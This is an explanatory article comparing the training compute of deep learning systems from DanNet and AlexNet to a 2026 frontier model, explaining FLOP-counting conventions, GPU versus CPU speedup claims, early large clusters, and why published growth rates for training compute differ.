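# Comparing the Compute of Deep Learning Across Hardware Generations, 2011 to 2026

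## What is compared when training runs a decade apart are set side by side?

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, a large program made of simple arithmetic, until its outputs are right. Researchers often measure the field's growth by how much arithmetic this adjustment, called training, takes. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 additions and multiplications to train, by OpenAI's count. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27, according to *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article. That is about two billion times as many as AlexNet took.

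The figures for recent models in that comparison are estimates because, as Bhatia notes, the big AI companies do not give details of how they train their systems. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, which would make the ratio roughly one billion. An online essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a 2026 run at 1.3 × 10^27, which would make the ratio nearly three billion.

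A bigger difficulty is that the two runs had little in common. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards made for video games. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman, in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips and the operations they carry out both differ, so interpreting the ratio of two billion requires knowing exactly what was counted for each run.

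### Operations, speeds and number formats

Training processes one example at a time, such as a photograph or a stretch of text. In the forward pass, the example goes through the network's layers. At each connection between layers, the chip multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight and adds the product to a running total. The chip then compares the output with the right answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the products do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit), can compute them at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to compute the pixels of an image, which is a similar problem.

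A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

This count depends on conventions. Chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, but some software tools for measuring networks count the pair as one, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns. Mixing the two methods introduces a factor-of-two error. The total also normally covers only the final training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 by that measure, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments before the final run are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute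 than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Many papers write both as "FLOPS". The popular unit petaflop/s-day is also easy to misread, because it measures an amount even though its name contains a speed. It is the work that a machine doing 10^15 operations per second completes in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and training GPT-6 Astra took roughly eleven million.

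A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Precision, or number format, is the number of bits that store each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8 and INT8, and 4 in FP4. (INT8 holds whole numbers, so speeds that include integer formats are given in OP/s.) Shorter numbers are rounded more coarsely, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so the same area of silicon can process more of them per second. Since 2017 Nvidia's AI chips have also included tensor cores, which multiply small matrices much faster than the chips' general-purpose cores. Programmers may have to adapt a network to use tensor cores fully, for instance by making the dimensions of its matrices multiples of eight.

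The speed on a chip's specification sheet is its peak performance, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Sheets for recent Nvidia chips often list two peak speeds for each number format. The dense figure counts every operation, and the sparse figure is twice as high because it assumes that half the values are zero and the chip can skip them. Epoch AI treats the sparse figure as relevant only to inference, the running of a finished model. The dense figure is the right one for training, so a chart that uses the sparse figure for a new chip and the dense figure for an old one shows twice the real growth.

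No real training run reaches its hardware's peak performance, because chips wait for data from memory, which has sped up more slowly than arithmetic, and in a large cluster they also wait for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes to its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

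Developers often leave the total out of their papers, so outsiders work it out from whatever else is public. If they know the machines, they can use the hardware method:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds of training × utilisation

If they know the network and the data, they can count:

training compute = FLOP per example in the forward pass × 3 × examples processed

"Examples processed" means the size of the dataset times the number of passes over it. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. In the backward pass, the chip computes how the error changes with each layer's weights and how it changes with the layer's inputs, and each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

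OpenAI had enough information about VGG, an image network from 2014, to estimate its training compute both by counting operations and from hardware and running time. A forward pass takes 16 billion multiply-adds, or 32 billion FLOP. Multiplying that by 3, by 1.2 million images and by 74 passes over them gives 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The hardware estimate starts from four graphics cards, each with a peak of 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s, running for 15 days. At 33 percent utilisation, that comes to 8.7 × 10^18 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds up to 10^19. The 33 percent is an assumption based on OpenAI's own experience, so the close match is partly luck, but the two methods rarely give very different results. In the worst of the cases that OpenAI worked both ways, a project in which a program designed and trained 12,800 small networks, counting gives 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gives 31. OpenAI aims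 only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

For language models there is a shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model reads in training. Each parameter is used in one multiply-add per token, which is 2 FLOP, and the backward pass adds 4 more, for a total of 6.

The shortcut works well but has limits that matter for old models. Epoch AI counts the operations layer by layer for the network in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That network had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, more than a third too high. Most of the excess comes from some 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers,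 because the chip looks up these parameters instead of multiplying by them. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. In today's much larger models, such tables hold a small share of the parameters. The shortcut does not work for image networks like AlexNet, because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Using AlexNet's 60 million or so parameters would give a total about twelve times too low. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the shortcut should include only the parameters in that part.

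Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, since this involves no guess about utilisation. The formula also does not depend on the chip, which helps when comparing training runs across hardware generations. The hardware method requires knowing both the chip and the number format, which papers often omit. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single Nvidia V100. The MedBERT paper does not give the number format or say whether the training used tensor cores, and Epoch AI reckons that this omission alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

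For the newest commercial models, neither method may be possible. Epoch AI then sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is public. These estimates are circular when used to study how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so Epoch AI advises excluding them from such analyses. It classes its figure for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports about the hardware, as speculative, with a 90 percent interval that extends 31-fold in either direction. There is little reason to think outsiders know GPT-6 Astra's compute better, so the opening ratio may be more uncertain than the spread of published guesses suggests.

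### Four quantities under one word

"Compute" can mean the number of operations used in a training run, the speed of a chip, or the speed per dollar. Claims about getting "more from the same compute" concern a fourth quantity, the capability reached per operation. New hardware distorts each of these four quantities differently.

The comparison from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra uses the number of operations in each training run. OpenAI argued for tracking this number, rather than the speed of one GPU or the capacity of the biggest data centre, as the one most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. The count does not depend on the hardware used. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for number format, so an 8-bit multiplication today counts the same as a 32-bit one in 2012. If operations on numbers with more bits do more useful work, a series that mixes formats overstates growth. Growth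 can also be understated if someone using the hardware method applies the 32-bit peak to a modern run done in 16 bits, which makes that run look too small.

A chip's measured speed depends much more on the choice of numerical precision. Epoch AI published yearly averages of peak speed for the hardware used in machine-learning papers. The 32-bit average rose from 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2012 to 6.47 × 10^13 in 2021, a 41-fold increase. But the 16-bit average for 2021 was 3.66 × 10^14, so a chart that switches from 32-bit to 16-bit partway through shows a 232-fold increase over the same period. The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the averages rest on only 35 publications and the 32-bit figure jumps sevenfold between 2018 and 2019, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of precision matters.

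Which line is right depends on the question. Mixing formats overstates how much faster chips became at the same task. But keeping the format at 32 bits understates how much faster they became at training, because developers of large models moved to 16 bits from about 2019 and chip designers put much of their effort there. Many published trends mix formats on purpose. For its trend in hardware speed, Epoch AI's *AI training compute database* uses the rate for whichever format each model trained in, and fills in the most likely format where nobody reported it.

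Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's speed divided by its price. Any distortion in the speed figure distorts this ratio by the same factor, and the choice of which price to use adds further uncertainty.

By contrast, mixing number formats understates gains in capability per operation, usually called algorithmic efficiency. This measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *All articles* summarises a 2024 estimate that better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months. Suppose a new model matches an old one's score with a tenth of the operations, but uses 16-bit operations where the old model used 32-bit ones. Counting operations gives a tenfold gain, but each new operation also takes fewer hardware resources, so the actual improvement is larger.

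### From doubling times to yearly growth

Studies of these trends report growth sometimes as a doubling time and sometimes as a factor per year. The conversion is

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | about 1.5× | about 340× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 270 million× |
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | about 750 trillion× |

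The first two doubling times for training compute come from Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which covers more than 120 systems. The third comes from an OpenAI study and applies to the years after 2012. A difference of two or three months in doubling time grows to a factor of millions by the end of the table.

Dividing 12 by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the doubling time in months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5× a year, which works out to the 5.2-month doubling time also shown there.

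The two-billion-fold ratio in training compute between AlexNet and GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to 31 doublings in 14 years, one every 5.4 months, or about 4.6× a year. Two data points can't show whether growth was steady in between. Because the error is spread over 14 years, even a large error in the ratio has a small effect on the yearly rate. If shorter number formats had inflated the ratio fourfold, the corrected growth would be 4.2× a year instead of 4.6×. In a comparison of two chips released two years apart, the same fourfold error would double the apparent yearly growth.

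## What did the GPU results of 2011 and 2012 run on?

AlexNet and the networks just before it trained on gaming cards in ordinary computers. Much larger machines existed at the time, and part of the later growth in training compute came from moving deep learning onto machines of that size. Any figure for growth since AlexNet divides by AlexNet's compute, so it depends as much on the size of that run as on the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

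### DanNet, 2011

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) described a program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The results form a new grid, called a map, and later layers apply more filters to these maps. The networks that Dan Cireşan's group built this way at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, later became known as DanNet.

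The group used one PC with a quad-core Intel Core i7-920 processor, 12 GB of memory and four Nvidia gaming cards, two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s. Its largest networks learned to recognise objects in NORB, a set of stereo photographs. One pass over the images took 35 minutes on a card and five passes were enough, so training took about three hours. This was fast enough for the group to train 100 copies from different random starting weights, which had an average error of 2.53 percent, against a previous record of 2.87 percent. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a set of such networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest later in 2011 with an error of 0.56 percent, about half the human test subjects' 1.19 percent.

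Cireşan and colleagues give no operation count, but they describe their network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs, in enough detail to calculate one. The most accurate version has 300 maps in each convolutional layer. It needs about 62 million multiply-adds per image, about 52 million of them in the middle convolutional layer. Each map in that layer has 8 × 8 values, and each value is a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 patch in all 300 maps of the previous layer, which makes 64 × 300 × 9 × 300 multiply-adds. Training on 50,000 images, then running the network on those images again and on 10,000 test images, takes about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The group's program did this in 532 seconds, so it ran at about 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 3 percent of a GTX 580's peak of 1.58 × 10^12.

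With OpenAI's usual assumption of 33 percent utilization, the hardware method would overestimate this run's compute about tenfold. Utilization may have been this low because the program adjusted the weights after every image, which left only one small image's worth of arithmetic to spread over the card's hundreds of arithmetic units. The group also left out much of the possible hand-tuning because it was slow and error-prone work and the program was fast enough without it.

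### AlexNet, 2012

AlexNet used very similar hardware. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports training it in five to six days on two GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each. Each card cost about $500 at release. The network did not fit on one card, so the researchers put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The cards' memory and the training time the researchers would tolerate limited the network's size, and they expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

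OpenAI estimated AlexNet's compute by both of the methods described earlier. From the hardware:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

By counting:

0.75 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 passes ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives the second result as 4.7 × 10^17, apparently because it rounded the multiply-adds up for print. The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues list work out to about 0.72 billion multiply-adds per image, which does give 4.7 × 10^17. The second convolutional layer accounts for the largest share, 224 million multiply-adds, since it has 186,624 outputs and each is a weighted sum of 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 inputs.

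The agreement matters because the two calculations share almost no inputs. Dividing the operation count by the two cards' peak output over five to six days gives a utilisation between 29 and 34 percent, so OpenAI's guess was about right here. The same guess is far off for DanNet's CIFAR-10 network, although the cards were of the same kind and the two runs were little more than a year apart.

OpenAI aims for its compute estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two or three for results from 2012 onwards, but only to within a factor of ten for earlier ones, because older computers varied more and many papers left out set-up details. The AlexNet estimate is probably more accurate than the stated error suggests, since its main uncertainty is the phrase "roughly 90 cycles" in the paper. A trend line that starts with AlexNet therefore has a much more reliable starting point than one that starts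 a year or two earlier.

The 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP covers one network, but the entry that won the 2012 competition averaged the predictions of seven. Five were similar to AlexNet. The other two had an extra layer and were first trained on all 15 million images in ImageNet as of late 2011, so each pass through the data took at least twelve times as much compute as one of AlexNet's. The winning entry therefore took well over five times the compute that charts show for it. The single network would still have won comfortably, since the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 18.2 percent of the images, compared with 15.3 percent for all seven networks together and 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

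Even AlexNet did not use the full speed of its cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval et al., 2013) reports between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the main operations of its own network with an overclocked GTX 580. AlexNet averaged about 0.5 × 10^12 per card, and DanNet's CIFAR-10 network about 0.05 × 10^12. The 2013 measurements cover only the heaviest operations, not a whole training run, but software and network design still changed the useful speed of one model of card by a factor of more than ten.

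### How much faster than a CPU?

Papers of the period often justified using GPUs by their speedup over ordinary processors (CPUs). Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reported speedups of up to 73 times. Cireşan and colleagues reported 10 to 60 times, depending on the size of the network. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), an earlier paper from the same group, cites a speedup of two orders of magnitude for convolutional networks. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a lower range of 2 to 24 times.

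Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, doubted that the chips themselves differed by so much. They tuned 14 short programs that do a lot of parallel arithmetic for both an Intel Core i7-960 CPU and an Nvidia GTX 280 GPU, and found the GPU only 2.5 times faster on average. It was more than ten times faster on one program, which detects collisions between objects, and slower on two. In the two tests closest to neural networks, it was 3.9 times faster at multiplying matrices and 2.8 times faster at convolution.

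The disagreement is easier to follow if one splits the speedup into two parts:

speedup = (GPU peak ÷ CPU peak) × (GPU utilisation ÷ CPU utilisation)

The ratio of peaks depends only on the chips, but the ratio of utilisations depends largely on how much effort went into each program, and a poorly optimised CPU program can make it very large. The i7-960 has four cores, and each can work on four 32-bit numbers at once using vector instructions. Its peak is 102 × 10^9 FLOP/s when a program uses all of this, but only 6.4 × 10^9, a sixteenth as much, when a program runs on one core without vector instructions. If a CPU matrix multiplication program had that flaw but was otherwise as good as the one Lee and colleagues used, the GPU's lead would rise from 3.9 times to about 62 times.

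Something like this had happened in at least one published comparison. An earlier study had reported a 114-fold GPU speedup for a fluid flow simulation. When Lee and colleagues spread the CPU version across all the cores, rearranged its data in memory and used vector instructions, the speedup fell to fivefold.

Cireşan's speedup has the same weakness. The 2011 paper describes the CPU program only as "compiler-optimized", but the slides of Cireşan's talk on this work, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, give a speedup of 40 to 80 times over a "single threaded" version, which used only one core. Lee and colleagues gained a factor of three to four by using all four cores of a similar processor. The same gain would reduce Cireşan's range to roughly 10 to 27 times. The peak speeds also suggest that the CPU program was inefficient. By Lee and colleagues'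 method, the i7-920's peak is about 85 × 10^9 FLOP/s, a nineteenth of a GTX 580's. A 60-fold speedup is possible only if the CPU program used less than a third as large a share of its chip's peak as the GPU program did, and the GPU program was itself far from efficient.

Raina and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They used both cores of a dual-core processor, with the faster of two highly optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic, and they included the time for moving data to and from the GPU. Their speedup was 16 times for a network with 4.2 million weights and 73 times for one with 45 million. They attributed the increase to larger matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. But their timings show that the GPU became only slightly more efficient. The number of weights rose 10.7-fold, the GPU's time 9.4-fold and the CPU's time 42-fold. Most of the extra speedup therefore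 came from the CPU taking longer per weight. The arithmetic per weight had not changed, which suggests a problem with memory or software. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed the same, the speedup for the large network would have been about 19 times.

Lee and colleagues were not neutral, because all twelve worked for Intel, which sold the CPUs. Intel had also helped to fund another sceptical comparison, from Georgia Tech, according to HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010). Nvidia objected that the GTX 280 was already its previous generation, and that Intel seemed to have run the GPU programs without optimising them, according to DV Hardware's *Intel*. The complaint about optimisation looks weak for matrix multiplication, where Lee and colleagues used Nvidia's own library. They also left out the time for data transfers, which helps the GPU. The complaint about the card's age is fair, because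 Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, a close relative of the GTX 280. Multiplying Lee and colleagues' GPU leads of 2.8 and 3.9 times by two to three gives a lead of roughly 6 to 12 times for the cards of 2011.

A good GPU was probably about ten times faster than a good CPU for this work, not a hundred times. That was still a large practical advantage. At the 94 × 10^9 FLOP/s that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication, one i7-960 would have needed 58 days for AlexNet's operations, and a real training program would have been slower. The published speedups overstate how much faster hardware became when deep learning moved to GPUs, because much of the measured difference came from poorly optimized CPU code.

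### The larger machines of the time

AlexNet was smaller than at least one other neural-network project of its day. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights at Google for three days, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They trained it on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons responded to human faces and distinguished them from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy.

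If each of those cores was as fast as an i7-960 core, the cluster's peak was about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 130 times that of AlexNet's two cards. With the 17 percent utilisation that OpenAI assumes for CPUs, the hardware method then gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 40 times AlexNet's total. This is probably much too high, because Coates and colleagues trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. They put each card's speed at about 10^12 FLOP/s with well-written code, so their run can't have taken much more than 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about four times AlexNet's total. Unless Google's run made many more passes over the data, most of its cluster's capacity went unused.

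The likely reason is communication between machines. Google split each copy of the network across 169 machines, which had to keep sending each other values. It trained five copies, which exchanged updates through a further set of servers. Coates and colleagues calculate that copying 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds to process a training image. They linked their machines with InfiniBand, a much faster network common in supercomputers. Their full cluster of 16 servers and 64 GPUs could train a network with 11 billion weights in about three days.

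The fastest supercomputer of 2011, the K computer in Kobe, Japan, was far larger than any of these. It reached about 10^16 FLOP/s on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, using 64-bit numbers, which are twice as long as those AlexNet used. At that speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 operations would take about 47 seconds.

Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 47 seconds, though. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 images, or about 840,000 times over 90 passes, and each adjustment depended on the one before. To finish in 47 seconds, the K computer would have had to complete an adjustment every 56 microseconds, with only 128 images to divide among tens of thousands of processors. Sending AlexNet's 60 million weights once over a link as fast as those in Coates and colleagues' cluster takes about 34 milliseconds, so sending them after every adjustment would take about eight hours. Using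 the whole machine would have required a much larger network or much larger batches of images between adjustments. According to OpenAI, techniques such as very large batches raised the limits on parallel training only in 2016 and 2017.

It is also unclear what a larger run would have achieved. When Coates and colleagues went from 1.8 billion weights to 11 billion, the accuracy of their best face-detecting neuron fell from 88.2 to 86.5 percent. They concluded that they had not yet found a combination of algorithm and network design that made good use of the extra scale. Others kept trying on existing machines. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) trained a network with 15 billion weights for eight days on 98 GPU nodes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and described the results as preliminary.

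### How much of the later growth was catching up?

AlexNet was small partly by choice and partly because nobody yet knew how to use more hardware well. The hardware of the time gives a rough estimate of how much compute could have grown without better chips. Coates and colleagues had 32 times as many GPUs as Krizhevsky and colleagues, and each was about as fast for this kind of work. Their cluster used parts that anyone could buy, and they published within a year of AlexNet. A factor of 32 is five of the 31 doublings in compute that separate AlexNet from GPT-6 Astra.

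The K computer sets the upper limit. Its peak speed was about 3,000 times that of AlexNet's two cards, so a run of the same length and utilisation could have used about 3,000 times as many operations, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Training that single neural network would have occupied one of the world's most expensive scientific instruments for most of a week.

Between a sixth and two-fifths of the doublings since 2012 could therefore have happened on hardware that existed by about 2012. A sixth seems the better guess for what a willing laboratory could have done, because both Google and Coates and colleagues had trouble turning more hardware into better results. The rest of the growth, a factor of at least 600,000, needed machines that did not exist in 2011, or much longer runs. At its benchmark speed, the K computer would take about 3,000 years to perform the operations in GPT-6 Astra's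 training.

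## How fast has training compute grown since then?

Published estimates of the growth in training compute since 2012 range from about 3.5× to more than 11× a year. The methods for counting operations are mostly the same, but the estimates cover different systems and periods, and a single Go-playing program accounts for a surprising share of the disagreement.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

The oldest estimate also gives the fastest growth. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published it in May 2018 as *AI and Compute*. They chose about 15 fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. They counted all operations equally, whatever their precision. Their chart runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to play Go in 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between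 the two, and the fitted trend doubled every 3.4 months.

The two end points alone give almost the same doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and the two publications are about 61 months apart, so compute doubled every 3.3 months on average. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

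OpenAI later added ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Up to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly the rate Moore's law gives for the number of transistors on a chip.

### Epoch AI's larger samples

Epoch AI's 2022 study, led by Jaime Sevilla, covered 123 systems from 1952 onwards. A system qualified if it learned from data, had reported experiments, advanced the state of the art and was notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers dropped five systems with unusually low compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the remaining systems' compute. To allow for errors in the estimates, they repeated each fit 1,000 times on random resamples, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

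| Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16 to 31 months |
| All, 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 months |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

The large-scale group consists of expensive company projects such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Epoch AI first picked them out by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. These systems started two to three orders of magnitude above others of their time, which left the group less room to grow quickly. Loosening the threshold until the group held 32 systems lengthened its doubling time only to 11.6 months, so the slower growth doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Epoch AI stated that it was not confident that these systems form a separate group.

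Epoch AI dropped that definition in its 2024 update, which had three times as many compute estimates, and instead called a model "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten largest to date when it came out. Training compute for frontier models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with growth slowing to about 4.2× a year after 2018. Under the old definition, the same data would have given 3.7× a year for the whole period. For all notable models, the rate was 4.1× a year.

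Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, the rate mentioned earlier, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. Along this trend, compute for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5× a year, but it cites Epoch AI's data, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

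### Why was the first figure so high?

The small sample, which Epoch AI drew attention to, can't be the main reason OpenAI found such fast growth. When Epoch AI restricted its own data to the years that OpenAI had studied, it had 31 systems, twice as many, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months. But with so few systems in OpenAI's sample, it was hard to see how uncertain the result was. Even with 31, the 95 percent interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so five years of data could not rule out the slower trend that Epoch AI later found.

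The choice of years mattered more. Epoch AI's trend line for September 2012 to December 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, but its line for the next four years starts at 5 × 10^19, a twentieth of that. The two lines have doubling times of 3.7 and 4.5 months, while a single line through the whole decade doubles only every 5.7 months. A few very large training runs near the end of the earlier period pulled the first line upwards.

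OpenAI's published calculations make it possible to see how much depends on the last system. Each row below starts from AlexNet.

| Last system | Rise since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Xception (images), October 2016 | 930-fold | 4.9 months |
| Neural Architecture Search, November 2016 | 4,100-fold | 4.1 months |
| Google's translation system, September 2016 | 15,000-fold | 3.5 months |
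| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017, OpenAI's estimate | 300,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's present estimate | 1,400-fold | 5.8 months |

The compute estimates for the two systems that best support the 3.4-month trend are both doubtful. For the translation system, OpenAI calculated the compute from the hardware and then multiplied it by a guessed factor of about 32, because Google had trained the production version on 100 to 1,000 times more data but for fewer passes. Without that factor, the doubling time up to this system would be 5.4 months.

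AlphaGo Zero is the more important case. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies that training it took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less, with no explanation for the difference. The lower figure probably counts only the compute used to adjust the program's weights and leaves out the games it played against itself to generate training data. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that simulating games took most of the training compute for AlphaGo Zero and its sister program, AlphaGo Master.

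Both ways of counting are defensible. AlphaGo Zero's simulated games did use Google's chips, but AlexNet's total doesn't include producing its 1.2 million photographs, so counting the games compares training plus data production with training alone. Without the games, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the two systems OpenAI used as end points. That is close to Epoch AI's result for the whole decade.

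### Steps that happen only once

AlexNet was also a very low starting point, since it used two gaming cards when larger machines existed. OpenAI's figures for Neural Architecture Search, the project that trained 12,800 small networks, show what happened next:

400 (from 2 GPUs to 800) × 2.7 (faster GPUs) × 5.1 (from 5.5 days to 28) ≈ 5,400-fold

So most of the rise in these four years came from using more GPUs at once. Before 2014, most results on OpenAI's chart used between one and eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Growth from a start of two GPUs can be fast because a company can buy more for a small part of its research budget. The number of GPUs rose 400-fold in the first four years, from two to 800, and another 400-fold increase would take 320,000. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000, an increase of at least 125-fold over the next ten years.

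Epoch AI's 2024 update offers a similar explanation for the slowdown around 2018. Until then, experiments may have been small compared with the hardware already available to developers, which Epoch AI calls a "compute overhang". Runs of more than about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrange. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the hardware available in 2012.

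Compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, almost twice as fast as for frontier models in general, because language models started far behind the largest image and game systems and were catching up. The largest language models caught up in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about 5× a year. Anyone who had projected the 9.5× rate forward would have mistaken a shift in the field's interests for a lasting rate of growth.

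Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that this source of growth could run out after 2027. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) found that the median training time of notable models rose from 347 hours (about two weeks) in 2023 to 1,572 hours (more than nine weeks) in 2025. Developers can't keep multiplying the length of runs for long, because a run that takes years would finish with outdated chips and methods. Faster chips and bigger budgets can add to growth for longer, though budgets are also limited.

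### Did the fast trend last until GPT-3?

Two publications gave opposite answers to this question within a year. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov estimated that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A run on the trend line would have used roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3.

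Some of Lyzhov's estimates were wrong. A reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards in calculating the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and that the total should be 6 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^23. Another reader cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have roughly fit the trend. That estimate assumed that hundreds of versions of the program had each trained for a full 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. DeepMind's wording was ambiguous, but Lyzhov pointed to a chart showing that new versions had replaced older ones during training. Epoch AI's table now gives 1.1 × 10^23, which supports Lyzhov's reading.

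Lohn and Musser (2022) took the opposite view, writing that the 3.4-month doubling had "continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". Their report, *AI and Compute*, shares its main title with OpenAI's article but came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

Their own figures don't fit a doubling time of 3.4 months. They put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's. That is about 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months. At 3.4 months per doubling, GPT-3 would have used about 140 million times as much compute as AlexNet.

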